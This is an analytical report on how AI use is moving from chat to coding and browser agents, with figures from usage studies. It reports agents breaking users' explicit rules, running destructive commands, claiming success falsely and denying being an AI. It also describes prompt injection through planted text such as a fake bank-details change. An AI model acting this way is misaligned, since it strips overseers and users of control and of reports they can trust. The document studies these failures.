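*D* = ½ × the sum of |*a(k)* − *c(k)*| over all categories.

*D* is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no categories in common. The sum is halved because it counts each percentage point of difference twice, once in the category that gains it and once in the category that loses it.

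Appel and colleagues published the shares of the eight largest categories for August 2025, which leaves the rest of each channel as a ninth.

| Kind of task | Claude.ai | API | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 36% | 44% | 8 |
| Office and administration | 8% | 10% | 2 |
| Education and libraries | 12% | 4% | 8 |
| Arts, design and media | 8% | 5% | 3 |
| Sciences | 7% | 7% | 0 |
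| Business and finance | 3% | 3% | 0 |
| Sales | 2% | 4% | 2 |
| Management | 3% | 3% | 0 |
| Everything else | 21% | 20% | 1 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 24 |

The differences add up to 24 points, and *D* is half of that, 12 points or 0.12. Relabelling 12% of the chat conversations, mostly from education to computing, would give the API's mix. The published shares are rounded to whole numbers, so this distance could be off by a point or two.

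*D* also limits how much training coverage can differ between the two channels. The combined share of any set of request types differs between the channels by at most *D*, and the types that training covers are one such set. With these nine categories, training that covered 95% of chat would cover at least 83% of API traffic.

If the API carries a fraction *w* of all traffic and chat carries the rest, category *k* makes up (1 − *w*) × *c(k)* + *w* × *a(k)* of the total. If a further fraction *d* of all traffic moves from chat to the API, and each channel keeps its own mix, the category's overall share changes by *d* × (*a(k)* − *c(k)*). Half the sum of the absolute changes across all categories is *d* × *D*.

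Moving 20% of all traffic from chat to the API would therefore shift the overall mix of topics by 0.2 × 12, or 2.4 points. That is small compared with the seven-point shift in how Claude.ai conversations divided between work, coursework and personal use in the three months to February 2026, though the school break caused part of that shift.

The formula assumes that traffic takes on the API's mix when it moves there, but this may not hold for coding. A programmer who takes a bug from Claude.ai to Claude Code is working on the same topic in a different way, so the overall mix of topics doesn't change.

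### Why coarse categories understate the gap

Merging categories can reduce the total measured difference between chat and API traffic but never increase it. Suppose letter-writing makes up 7% of chat and 2% of API traffic, while updating records makes up 1% of chat and 8% of API traffic. If both are merged into a single office work category, it makes up 8% of chat and 10% of API traffic, a difference of two points. Counted separately, letter-writing differs by five points and updating records by seven, for a total of 12.

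In the same August samples, chat and API traffic differ more in how people work with Claude than in topic. Automation accounted for 49% of chat and 77% of API traffic, augmentation for 47% and 12%, and the remainder for 4% and 11%. The differences are 28, 35 and seven points, so *D* is 35 points, nearly three times the distance by topic.

Sorting requests by both topic and way of working would give a distance of at least 35 points between chat and API traffic, because splitting categories can't reduce the distance. Moving 20% of traffic to the API would then shift the overall distribution by at least seven points rather than 2.4. The coverage guarantee would also be much weaker. If training covered 95% of chat, the distance alone would guarantee no more than 60% coverage of API traffic, though actual coverage could be higher.

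Even a 35-point distance does not capture some differences that matter for the model's conduct, such as whether it can send email or whether anyone reads its replies. In the earlier example, training covered all of chat but only half of agent work, so the distance between chat and agent work had to be at least 50 points. Moving 30% of traffic to agents cut coverage by 15 points (0.3 × 50).

Finer categories aren't always better, though. Chance differences between two samples also add to *D*, and with thousands of rare categories they could produce a sizeable distance between two samples of the same traffic. Anthropic's privacy threshold also limits how fine the categories can be. For the August data, each group needed 500 conversations from at least 250 accounts.

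### How each company's customers shape its figures

Claude's chat and API traffic differ by 12 points, but the gap between different companies' customers can be much larger. On OpenRouter, programming and technology made up more than 80% of Claude's tokens. Roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two-thirds of the tokens for DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, which left at most a third for programming and technology. At those times, the two developers were at least 47 points apart. This gap is measured in tokens and uses OpenRouter's categories, so it isn't directly comparable with the 12-point gap. But it suggests that people's choice of model can matter at least as much as whether they use chat or an API.

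Chat use also varies by country. In August 2025, coding tasks made up over half of Claude.ai use in India, compared with about a third worldwide. A developer with customers mainly in India might see chat requests that resemble API traffic more closely.

OpenRouter's data is biased toward people who want to choose among many models. It may not include large companies that buy directly from a single developer, and it does not include people who run small open models on their own computers. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that such local use is missing and suggest that total use of small models could have grown even while their share on OpenRouter fell.

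A company's mix of customers can also change quickly. For most of the period that Aubakirova and colleagues studied, programming often made up more than 80% of the tokens xAI's models handled. In late November 2025, shortly after some consumer apps began offering an xAI model for free, the shares of roleplay and academic work rose noticeably.

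## Tracking the move from conversation to coding agents

When a programmer takes a bug from chat to a coding agent, the topic stays the same, but the model receives far more text, most of it not from the programmer. The model may also take dozens of actions before anyone looks at the result.

### What an agent does with one instruction

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains how OpenAI's Codex program connects the user, a model and a set of tools. The model only reads and writes text, and Codex carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Suppose the wholesaler's programmer types, "Stop sending reminders to customers who have already paid."

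1. Codex builds a prompt in which the programmer's sentence comes last. Ahead of it go OpenAI's instructions for the model, descriptions of the available tools, rules about which folders the model may change and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the programmer's files, and the name of the current folder.
2. The model reads the prompt and writes either a message to the programmer or a tool call, such as a command to open the billing code.
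3. If the model writes a tool call, Codex runs it and adds the output to the end of the prompt. The model then reads the longer prompt and chooses its next step.
4. The loop continues until the model writes a message instead of a tool call, which ends the turn. The message might say that the bug is fixed, or it might ask a question.
5. When the programmer replies, a new turn begins with the earlier messages and tool calls still in the prompt. If the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version.

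Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Codex sends the full prompt with every API request, so if a programmer types one sentence and the agent makes ten tool calls in a row, that sentence appears in eleven requests.

A chat assistant would answer that sentence once, and the programmer would read the answer before changing anything. The agent makes a choice on every pass through the loop. For example, it could test its fix on a copy of the customer database or on the live one, and the programmer might never notice which it used.

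The agent also has to work out whose instructions it is following. OpenAI labels each part of the prompt with a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. Standing instructions from files have the same role as the programmer's own message, even if a colleague wrote them months ago for a different purpose.

Software limits on the agent help, but they have gaps. Codex can restrict the files and network connections available to its own command tool, but this doesn't cover tools the user has connected from elsewhere. Instructions can also be lost when a long history is condensed. If the programmer said at the start not to touch the live database, the agent can follow that rule later only if the condensed version includes it.

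### How much work one message sets off

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session has about four turns. Each human message leads to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Claude writes about 2,400 words per turn.

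Data from outside Anthropic shows a similar pattern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had installed a tool that logs their work with coding agents. By September 2026 the collection held more than 229,000 human prompts and 2 million tool calls, or about nine tool calls per prompt. These programmers are early adopters who work in public. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, so it is less informative about other agents.

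Anthropic also used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and classify them by who made them. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Claude took about eight actions per message when the user kept control of execution, and about 16 when Claude controlled the planning.

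Most of an agent's choices are therefore about how to do something a person has already decided on. In making these choices, a coding agent can misbehave while still pursuing its assigned goal, for instance by copying a password into a file.

People who know more about the task get more work out of each message. Anthropic rated users' expertise on a five-point scale and found that a typical novice's message led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert's. Much of that gap seems to come from the kinds of work experts bring. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model family, each step up the scale added 9% more actions, or about 41% over four steps, compared with a raw gap of 140%.

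### The same topic in a different situation

In its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic compared how much Claude decides for itself in Claude Code and in its chat and Cowork products. A classifier rated Claude's autonomy in each conversation from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average, and higher for 26 of the 31 kinds of output compared. The gap was 0.53 points for scripts and code snippets.

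People could delegate more of the same work in Claude Code, or use it for different work that leaves more to the model. If *s(k)* is the share of a product's sessions that produce output *k*, and *a(k)* is the average autonomy rating of those sessions, the product's overall autonomy rating is the sum of *s(k)* × *a(k)* across all outputs. The first change would raise *a(k)*, and the second would change *s(k)*.

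Anthropic attributes about two thirds of the gap, or roughly 0.25 points, to people delegating more of the same tasks, and the other third, about 0.12 points, to the different mix of outputs. A developer who tracked only what people ask for would therefore miss most of the difference.

A blog post typically takes 13 rounds of exchange in chat but a single prompt in Claude Code. Suppose the wholesaler wants a post about late payment, and the draft needs a statistic that nobody has supplied. In chat, the owner can provide the figure or question a doubtful one between rounds. In Claude Code, the agent has to look for the figure, leave it out, flag the gap or make one up, and the owner first sees the result in the finished post.

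Training on chats about blog posts would cover the topic but might include few examples of that choice. A user who sends a single prompt may still give just as much guidance, though. The prompt could contain a two-page brief, or the agent could find the company's style guide among its files.

The product also seems to matter more than the model behind it. Opus, Anthropic's more capable line of models, served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. When Anthropic compared only conversations that used its Sonnet models, the autonomy gap shrank from 0.37 points to 0.26, about 70% of its original size. Users still chose which product to open, so some of the remaining gap may reflect who prefers Claude Code. A model also rated the transcripts, which look quite different in the two groups. Even the original gap is modest on a scale with a range of four points.

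### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can instead let every action through automatically, which Anthropic calls full auto-approve. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but now do so by letting it run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

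That is plausible, but the figures compare people with different amounts of experience, and the most experienced group used the agent unusually often. Anthropic looked at accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and published its findings in mid-February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

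Approvals come before an action, while an interruption may come after the agent has done the damage. At about ten actions per turn, interrupting 9% of turns means stepping in about once every 110 actions. The most common reason people gave for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% interrupted because Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much.

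Human involvement is less common in more complex tasks. On Anthropic's API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex tasks. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and experienced users may also assign more of the complex tasks.

An agent can make up for some of this by stopping to ask. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also asked more often than people interrupted it. Of the times Claude stopped, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches and 11% were to request approval before acting.

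Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, which they note is much lower than the rate Anthropic reported. Users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The two studies cover different users and dates, and they may not count the same stops as requests for clarification. Until someone applies one definition to both datasets, it is unsafe to assume that an agent will usually ask before a doubtful step.

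In Baumann and colleagues' data, users most often checked the agent's work after it had finished. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Checking afterwards works well for unreleased code, which the programmer can discard. It is much less useful if the agent has already changed a live database or sent reminders.

### What users object to

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a model to search 20,574 sessions from code editors and command-line tools for episodes in which a developer objected because the agent had departed from what the developer said or meant. Two experts checked 200 of the episodes and judged 93% genuine.

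In 38% of the episodes, the agent broke an explicit rule. Some agents marked tasks as finished without the approval the developer had asked for, and one turned a small change to a database column into a full migration. A few ran destructive commands without authorization. In 27% of episodes the agent misread what the developer wanted, and in 23% it misreported its own work, for example by claiming success too early. An episode could fall into more than one group.

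Broken rules and false reports matter more for an agent than for a chat assistant, because an agent has to follow a rule through many actions and the user often relies on its closing message to learn what it did. Broken rules made up 49% of episodes in command-line tools and 32% in editors. The command-line sessions come mostly from 2026 and many of the editor sessions are older, so the difference in dates may explain part of the gap.

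The overall rate of these episodes fell over time, while rule-breaking and false reports made up a growing share of those that remained. This fits the earlier worry that skill can improve faster than conduct, but because the overall rate fell, rule-breaking and false reports may not have become more common. About 90% of episodes made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust, rather than causing irreversible damage.

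Tang and colleagues could find only problems that users noticed and complained about in the log. The median Codex session in their data contains a single human message, which gives the user almost no chance to complain, so their method works worst where people delegate the most. It also misses false reports that users believe. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis of their sessions by Transluce, a research group that studies AI behaviour. Transluce searched for misconduct directly and found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of the sessions.

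### Larger tasks

People are also giving agents bigger jobs. Johnston and colleagues tracked this by having gpt-5-mini estimate how much hands-on time each Codex request would take an experienced person. They used their 0.1% sample of personal accounts that allow training on their data.

| Users who sent at least one request this large in the month | December 2025 | May 2026 | Growth in requests per user that could explain the rise |
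|---|---|---|---|
| Over one hour of human work | 35.4% | 70.2% | 2.8 times |
| Over eight hours of human work | 2.1% | 25.6% | 14 times |

The last column is a test of whether people simply sent more requests. If each request has a fixed chance *p* of being that large, the share of users who send at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of requests per user. If people had only sent more requests, both rows would imply the same growth in *n*, but they imply very different growth, so the requests themselves probably became larger.

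The calculation treats all users as alike, although their habits differ. Even with those differences, sending *c* times as many requests can multiply the share of users who send a large one by at most *c*. The eight-hour share grew about twelvefold, so volume alone would have required at least twelve times as many requests per user. New users may also account for some of the change, because the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026.

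Johnston and colleagues compared the model's time estimates with the times of fast competitive programmers, and the estimates tended to be longer. If the model overestimates by a similar amount every month, the 25.6% figure is too high but the growth is still real. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) calls the thresholds "directional rather than exact", which seems fair.

Users tend to ask for most of the work in their first message. The first message in a Codex thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to request work that would take a person over an hour. Later messages mostly refine what the agent has produced. The agent therefore makes many of its choices before getting any feedback from the user.

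### Parallel agents and saved skills

Codex users can start a second agent while the first is still working, but most don't. In the week before 11 June 2026, 63.9% of personal users and 67.4% of business users never had two agents running at once for more than 30 seconds. Most of the others never ran more than two at once. Among OpenAI's own staff, only 10.7% kept to one agent at a time.

One conversation can also involve several agents. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the main agent gave at least one task to a subagent, a helper that it starts. The main agent, rather than a person, writes the subagent's instructions. If it leaves out the rule about the live database, the subagent won't have that rule in its instructions and may break it.

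Saved skills have spread faster than parallel work. A skill is a reusable set of instructions, sometimes with scripts and connections to other software, that an agent can load when needed. The share of weekly Codex users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June. Growth came especially from plugins, which package skills with such connections, and from skills that users or their companies wrote for themselves. Baumann and colleagues found skills in 28% of Claude Code sessions, though shares of sessions and shares of users aren't directly comparable.

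With a skill, the human message can become even shorter while the inherited instructions grow. The wholesaler's bookkeeper could type "do the monthly reminders" and leave the rest to a procedure that someone else wrote last year. A sample of human messages would contain only those four words. If the procedure calls for threatening legal action after 30 days, the agent has to decide whether the bookkeeper wants that for a customer who is disputing the bill.

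### Is this still only software?

Most agent work concerns software. In OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, which covers more than 10 million messages from business customers, coding and "system or agent operations" together made up nearly 75% of the messages to agents. In ChatGPT, writing was still the most common use. Johnston and colleagues found that five software-related categories accounted for a large share of Codex requests in every group of users: engineering operations, writing code, understanding code, checking code and managing applications.

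A skeptic could reasonably say that the shift to agents has so far added one new, fairly well-defined kind of traffic. On this view, developers could cover much of it by building training environments from code repositories, tests and permission rules.

However, these categories cover quite different situations. Engineering operations includes repairing live systems and handling login credentials as well as merging code. "Managing applications" includes filling in customer records and operating websites, which few people would call programming. In Baumann and colleagues' data, understanding existing code was the most common specific purpose of a prompt, at 18%, compared with 12% for creating new code. More than 45% of tool calls ran terminal commands rather than editing files.

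Another 31.5% of the prompts fell into "other". The model that labelled them saw each prompt without the conversation around it, so a reply like "yes, do the second one" would have been hard to classify. A rise in such messages could be mistaken for a rise in new kinds of request, or could hide a real one.

The mix of tasks within Claude Code is also changing quickly. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. Operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%. Writing documents and analyzing data rose from a combined share of about 10% to 20%. Compared with April traffic, a training set with the October mix would have had too much debugging and about half as much writing and analysis.

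People outside software jobs now program with coding agents too. More than a quarter of the work that OpenAI's business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding. Anthropic inferred people's occupations from their sessions, where it could, and compared how often sessions that changed code ended in success with hard evidence, such as passing tests. The rate was 34% for people in software jobs and 29% for everyone else. The wholesaler could therefore get working code almost as often as a programmer would, but still be unable to tell whether it stores customers' bank details safely.

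Data from Baumann and colleagues suggests that this risk is real even among developers. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Their security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines of such code, compared with 0.12 in code that people wrote themselves. Part of the gap may exist because people give agents different kinds of projects from those they code themselves. An honest warning about untested code matters more to users who can't read the code.

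There is more reason to doubt that findings about supervision apply outside programming. Nearly everything known about how people approve, interrupt and correct agents comes from programming, where a user can run the code and see whether it works. OpenAI says software moved to agents first partly because it offers clear context and easy testing. Anthropic warns that the habit of letting an agent run and stepping in later may develop more slowly, or take another form, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. For example, a lawyer has no test suite to show that a contract drafted by an agent is missing a clause.

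## Tracking the spread of agents to browsers, office software and personal accounts

Most work outside programming happens on websites, in office software and in personal accounts. An agent can use these by operating the screen as a person would, or through a connection to a particular account.

### How a model operates a screen

Suppose the wholesaler asks an agent to pay a supplier's bill on the supplier's website. The harness, the program that connects the model to the browser, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the owner's request. The model writes its next action, such as a click at a certain point on the screen. The harness performs the click and sends back a new screenshot, and the loop repeats as it does for a coding agent.

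Some browser agents read a text version of the page instead of a picture. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) explains that the harness numbers each button or field, and the model gives the number of the one to click. Some agents use both text and pictures.

A defined tool has a fixed purpose. If a programmer gives an agent a "send reminder" tool that accepts a customer number and one of three templates, the agent can send the wrong reminder to the wrong customer, but it can't use the tool to close a bank account. Clicking, by contrast, can open an invoice, accept a contract or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

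Permissions are harder to write for a browser tool than for a tool with one narrow use. *How are AI agents used?* contrasts a tool for transferring cryptocurrency, which has a clear risk profile, with a browser tool that can download both the files a user needs and malware. A company can block the cryptocurrency tool or require approval for it, but the browser tool would be almost useless if every click needed approval.

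The screen also shows text that neither the user nor the developer wrote, such as product reviews, adverts and messages from strangers. Someone can plant instructions in this text for agents to follow, an attack called prompt injection. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) notes that browser agents work on sites whose owners may have no relationship with the agent's developer and no way to negotiate terms with it.

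Developers have become more interested in tools that let agents change something, such as by editing a file or sending a message, rather than only read or analyze. In the dataset behind *How are AI agents used?*, these tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Tools for open-ended settings, such as a browser or a whole computer, rose from 41% to 50%. These figures count installations, mostly of software tools, so they may reflect what programmers were trying out more than what agents did every day.

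### What connectors and plugins add

A connector gives an agent defined tools for using one service, so the agent doesn't have to work through the service's on-screen interface. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026), the iCloud connectors let ChatGPT read and change calendar events, search a user's mail, look up contacts and send email. OpenAI gives the example of a sales plugin that connects a team's playbook to its customer database so the agent can draft a reply from current records and past proposals.

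Connectors allow an agent fewer actions but give it more to act on. An agent with access to a mailbox can read years of correspondence, and anyone who knows the address can send it text. Even read-only access can expose a lot. iAfrica reported that OpenAI let ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States link accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions and ask about their spending and long-term plans.

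The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* describes shared agents for teams, which companies can set to require approval before sending an email or creating a calendar entry. OpenAI's sales team uses one to qualify new leads, and OpenAI says the agent drafts follow-up emails in the salesperson's inbox. The salesperson can check the drafts but may never look at a lead that the agent ruled out.

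### Homework, shopping and email in Comet

The most detailed public study of a browser agent covers Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI search company Perplexity. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) classified all the agent requests that 100,000 users made between July and October 2025. They counted a request only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, so a plain web search didn't qualify.

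Productivity tasks such as editing documents and managing accounts made up 36% of requests, followed by learning and research at 21%, media at 16% and shopping at 10%. About 55% of requests were personal, 30% professional and 16% educational. Perplexity excluded business accounts, which probably lowers the professional share.

The most common single task was help with course exercises, at 9.4%. This label doesn't distinguish between explaining a problem and filling in a graded quiz. Both chat assistants and browser agents can give a student the answers, but browser agents can also submit them.

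Email, messaging and social sites, including LinkedIn, accounted for about 29% of requests. Searching for messages was the most common email task, appearing in 49% of email requests. Neither sending email nor buying goods was among the ten most common tasks, so each appeared in at most 3.3% of all requests. In autumn 2025, people mostly used the agent to find, summarize and edit things, and much less often to send email or buy goods.

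The users were also unusual. People in digital technology made up 28% of the agent's users, and students another 12%. People with access from the first day made nine times as many agent requests per person as those who gained access in October. But the first group had 105 days to make them and the October group only 20, so the first group's daily rate per person could be less than double the October group's.

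### Longer jobs on Perplexity Computer

Perplexity released a more autonomous agent, Computer, on 25 February 2026. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that cumulative requests had reached 84 times the first week's total by late May. If use had stayed constant, the total after 90 days would have been about 13 times the first week's, so the average week had about 6.5 times as many requests as the first. The study doesn't give the number of requests in the first week after launch, which was probably small.

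Research and analysis made up 25.8% of requests, and creating documents and other files made up 18.6%. Software and IT was the most common subject, at only 13.8%, ahead of finance at 10.8%. Healthcare accounted for 6.8% and law for 5.5%.

Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues found 10,000 cases in which the same person typed nearly the same opening request into the agent, Computer, and into Perplexity's ordinary search product. They kept only Computer sessions in which the agent did something beyond finding and combining information, such as running code or creating a file. Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for search. It paused for the user at least once in 38% of sessions, most often to request approval.

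Users stopped Computer in 3.7% of sessions and search in 3.4%. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that people largely trusted the agent to finish, but users may instead have gone to do something else. Per minute of running time, users stopped Computer about one fortieth as often as search, as one would expect if few people watch a 26-minute job.

Only 7.9% of these Computer sessions used a connector, though those that did averaged 15 connector calls. The matching method probably understates connector use, because people are unlikely to type "email this to my accountant" into a search engine, so few such requests would have had a match. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* points out that three of the study's four authors work for Perplexity and that they tested no competing product. That is a good reason to be wary of the study's claims about time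 and cost savings, but it matters less for the mix of topics.

### Office work in Cowork and Codex

Anthropic's Cowork has a similar mix of uses. The company's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) covers 1.2 million sessions from more than 600,000 organizations from 11 to 31 May. Business processes and operations, such as combining scattered updates into a report or reconciling spreadsheets, made up 33.4% of sessions. Writing and other content made up 16.4%, software development and infrastructure together 15.7%, sales 4%, legal and compliance work 1.3% and customer support 0.8%.

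The largest category, "business process and operations", is so large partly because finance, marketing and human resources had no categories of their own, and much of that work was counted there. Preparing payroll and formatting an onboarding checklist could both fall in this category, though a mistake in payroll does far more harm. Anthropic also capped the number of sessions sampled each hour, so the data can't show how fast Cowork was growing.

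OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (August 2026) reports that the number of weekly Codex users at business customers grew 108-fold in legal roles between February and the summer. Over the same period, it grew 41-fold in both sales and recruiting, 26-fold in marketing, and fivefold among engineers.

OpenAI didn't publish the starting numbers. If 20 lawyers and 10,000 engineers at its customers used Codex in February, 2,160 lawyers and 50,000 engineers would have used it by the summer, and engineers would still have accounted for nearly all of the increase. Few lawyers probably used Codex at first, since even in June it produced only 1.9% of the average legal employee's output tokens. Easier access may explain part of the growth, since Johnston and colleagues mark the release of desktop apps and an update for knowledge work on their growth chart.

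According to OpenAI, "system and agent operations" made up 32% of recruiting teams' messages and 26% of sales teams' messages, and coding made up almost 60% of designers' messages to agents. A new user in a sales department may therefore make requests that look technical even though the agent is working with customers' records.

### Dots and Muse

Consumer agents brought the same abilities to a wider public in autumn 2026. Forlini reported that OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's competing agent, Muse, in a month and a half.

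Someone who sets up a Muse account may never let the agent spend money. But if one account in a hundred were used to request one purchase a week, Muse would make 100,000 purchases a week.

Developers were preparing for such requests well before these launches. In the data behind *How are AI agents used?*, the number of published tool packages that could make payments rose about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The number of agent tools of all kinds grew 36-fold over the same period, so payment tools probably grew along with the rest rather than taking a larger share.

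### Why API tool calls give a different picture

Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API sample from late 2025 and early 2026, and no other field exceeded a few percent. Just over half of the calls fell outside software or into categories such as "other", spread thinly over customer service, sales, finance, e-commerce and many smaller uses. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* therefore goes too far in its headline.

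| Data | Period | What was counted | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public API | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Tool calls | Nearly 50% |
| Perplexity Computer | February to May 2026 | Requests | 13.8% |
| Claude Cowork | May 2026 | Sessions | 15.7% |
| OpenAI's business customers | Published August 2026 | Messages to agents | Nearly 75%, including "system or agent operations" |

These figures are compatible. Coding jobs use many tool calls, so they make up a large share of the API sample. Programmers who use Claude can write software in Claude Code, so a larger share of Cowork use is office work. OpenAI's 75% includes work on customer records and other applications that Anthropic might classify as sales or operations.

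In Anthropic's data, about 80% of the tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a need for human approval, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. But if each of an agent's jobs consists of 124 harmless calls and then an email to a customer, 0.8% of its actions are irreversible even though every job includes one. For office work, the share of jobs that contain an irreversible action would be more useful, but Anthropic can't count jobs on its API.

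Retrieving patients' medical records and deploying fixes to live web applications were among the riskier groups of calls. Agents trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk. Some of these actions may have been simulations, and Anthropic believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. Agents may therefore have done dangerous things for real customers less often than the sample suggests.

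By December 2026, the API and Comet samples are old. Comet's data ends the day before Perplexity began rolling out an agent that could work across several tabs. The Cowork and Codex figures are newer but also predate important changes. In July, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Cowork's scheduled tasks could now run while the user's computer was off. In September, OpenAI (2026) released GPT-6 Astra with improved computer use. None of the usage samples covers Dots or Muse.

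The API sample is still good evidence that software dominated agents' tool calls at the start of the year, but it is weak evidence about what people ask agents to do now.

### Judgements that a chat rarely requires

An agent that sends the wholesaler's reminders has to consider the customer as well as the owner. It shouldn't invent a legal threat to get a bill paid faster, and if the customer asks whether a person is reading their replies, it shouldn't pretend to be one. The same applies to a recruiting agent and the job candidates it screens out.

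*The 2025 AI Agent Index* records that Amazon threatened legal action because Comet didn't identify itself as an agent. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested browser agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity on online surveys in February 2026. Claude's agent correctly identified itself 33 times, called itself ChatGPT once and denied using a language model once. Perplexity's agent completed the survey in all ten trials with the simplest prompt. Even an agent that identifies itself honestly can spoil a survey meant to collect people's own opinions.

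An agent that spends money has to interpret how much authority it has. Suppose the owner says "reorder the usual boxes", but the usual boxes now cost 30% more, and a cheaper supplier requires a monthly subscription. The agent could pay the higher price, accept the subscription or ask. The owner could ignore a chatbot's poor advice to subscribe, but an agent that signed up would have committed the owner to paying.

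Text inside documents causes a different problem, since some of it should be followed. An agent planning payments should normally take into account an invoice's instruction to "pay within 14 days", but a message on an invoice saying "our bank details have changed, please update your records" may come from a thief. The agent has to work out what the owner would want done with such text rather than ignore every instruction in a document, and it has to check a change of bank details through some other route.

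Connected accounts also contain far more information than most tasks need. An agent searching the owner's mailbox for a delivery date may come across a message about an employee's illness, which the owner would probably never have pasted into a chat. The agent should not mention the illness in its report or copy it into another tool.

Approval prompts help with some of these choices. For example, an agent can show the owner an email's text and recipient before sending it. But the owner may not know which document led the agent to write the email, and nobody may be available to approve a task that runs at 6 a.m. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* also found that Comet proceeded on its own once started, whereas OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asked for approval of sensitive operations. The product therefore partly determines how much a model must decide without approval.

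### What nobody has published about computer use

None of these studies shows what share of requests to a major developer's models involves operating a screen. *FP-Agent* (2026) lists browser agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and Meta, but only Perplexity's has a public study of comparable detail, and that study counts browser control together with actions through connectors.

Other sources leave out the same information. Anthropic sorted Cowork sessions by kind of work, not by how the agent did it, and its June Economic Index report groups Cowork with ordinary chat. OpenAI's count of Codex turns with external tools doesn't separate clicking through a website from other tool use. Download data can show that developers installed a browser tool, but not what an agent then used it for, such as reading the news or moving money.

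The missing figures that would be most useful for alignment are the share of computer-use sessions that end with the agent sending a message, making a purchase or deleting something, and how often a person approved that step. Without them, developers who want to build training environments from public data on browser use must rely mainly on what Comet's early users asked for in 2025.

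## Judging whether unusual requests are becoming more common

The claim that unusual requests are becoming more common could mean that rare kinds of request make up a larger share of traffic, that people make more kinds of request, or that models receive more rare requests because total traffic has grown. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, if a service grows tenfold and its mix of requests stays the same, its models receive ten times as many rare requests.

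Training coverage depends only on the share of requests that are unusual, so growth in volume alone doesn't change it. The number of cases also matters when the harm can't be undone. If an agent deletes a company's customer database, millions of successful requests do little to make up for the loss.

### The ten most common tasks

Anthropic's Economic Index reports give the combined share of the ten most common O\*NET tasks in each channel.

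| Sample | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 21% | Not sampled |
| August 2025 | 23% | 28% |
| November 2025 | 24% | 32% |
| February 2026 | 19% | 33% |

Chat became more varied between November and February, after slowly becoming less varied over the previous ten months. API traffic became more concentrated, mostly before November. One task, correcting software errors, made up 6% of Claude.ai conversations and about 10% of API records in November.

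The top ten tasks' share of usage is weak evidence of how common rare tasks are. Anthropic saw more than 3,000 distinct tasks on Claude.ai in November. The five percentage points that the top ten then lost could all have gone to the next forty tasks, leaving the share of rare tasks unchanged. In its March edition, Anthropic reports more questions about sports, the weather, product comparisons and home maintenance. Chat training data very probably includes these everyday subjects, so its coverage of Claude.ai traffic may not have fallen.

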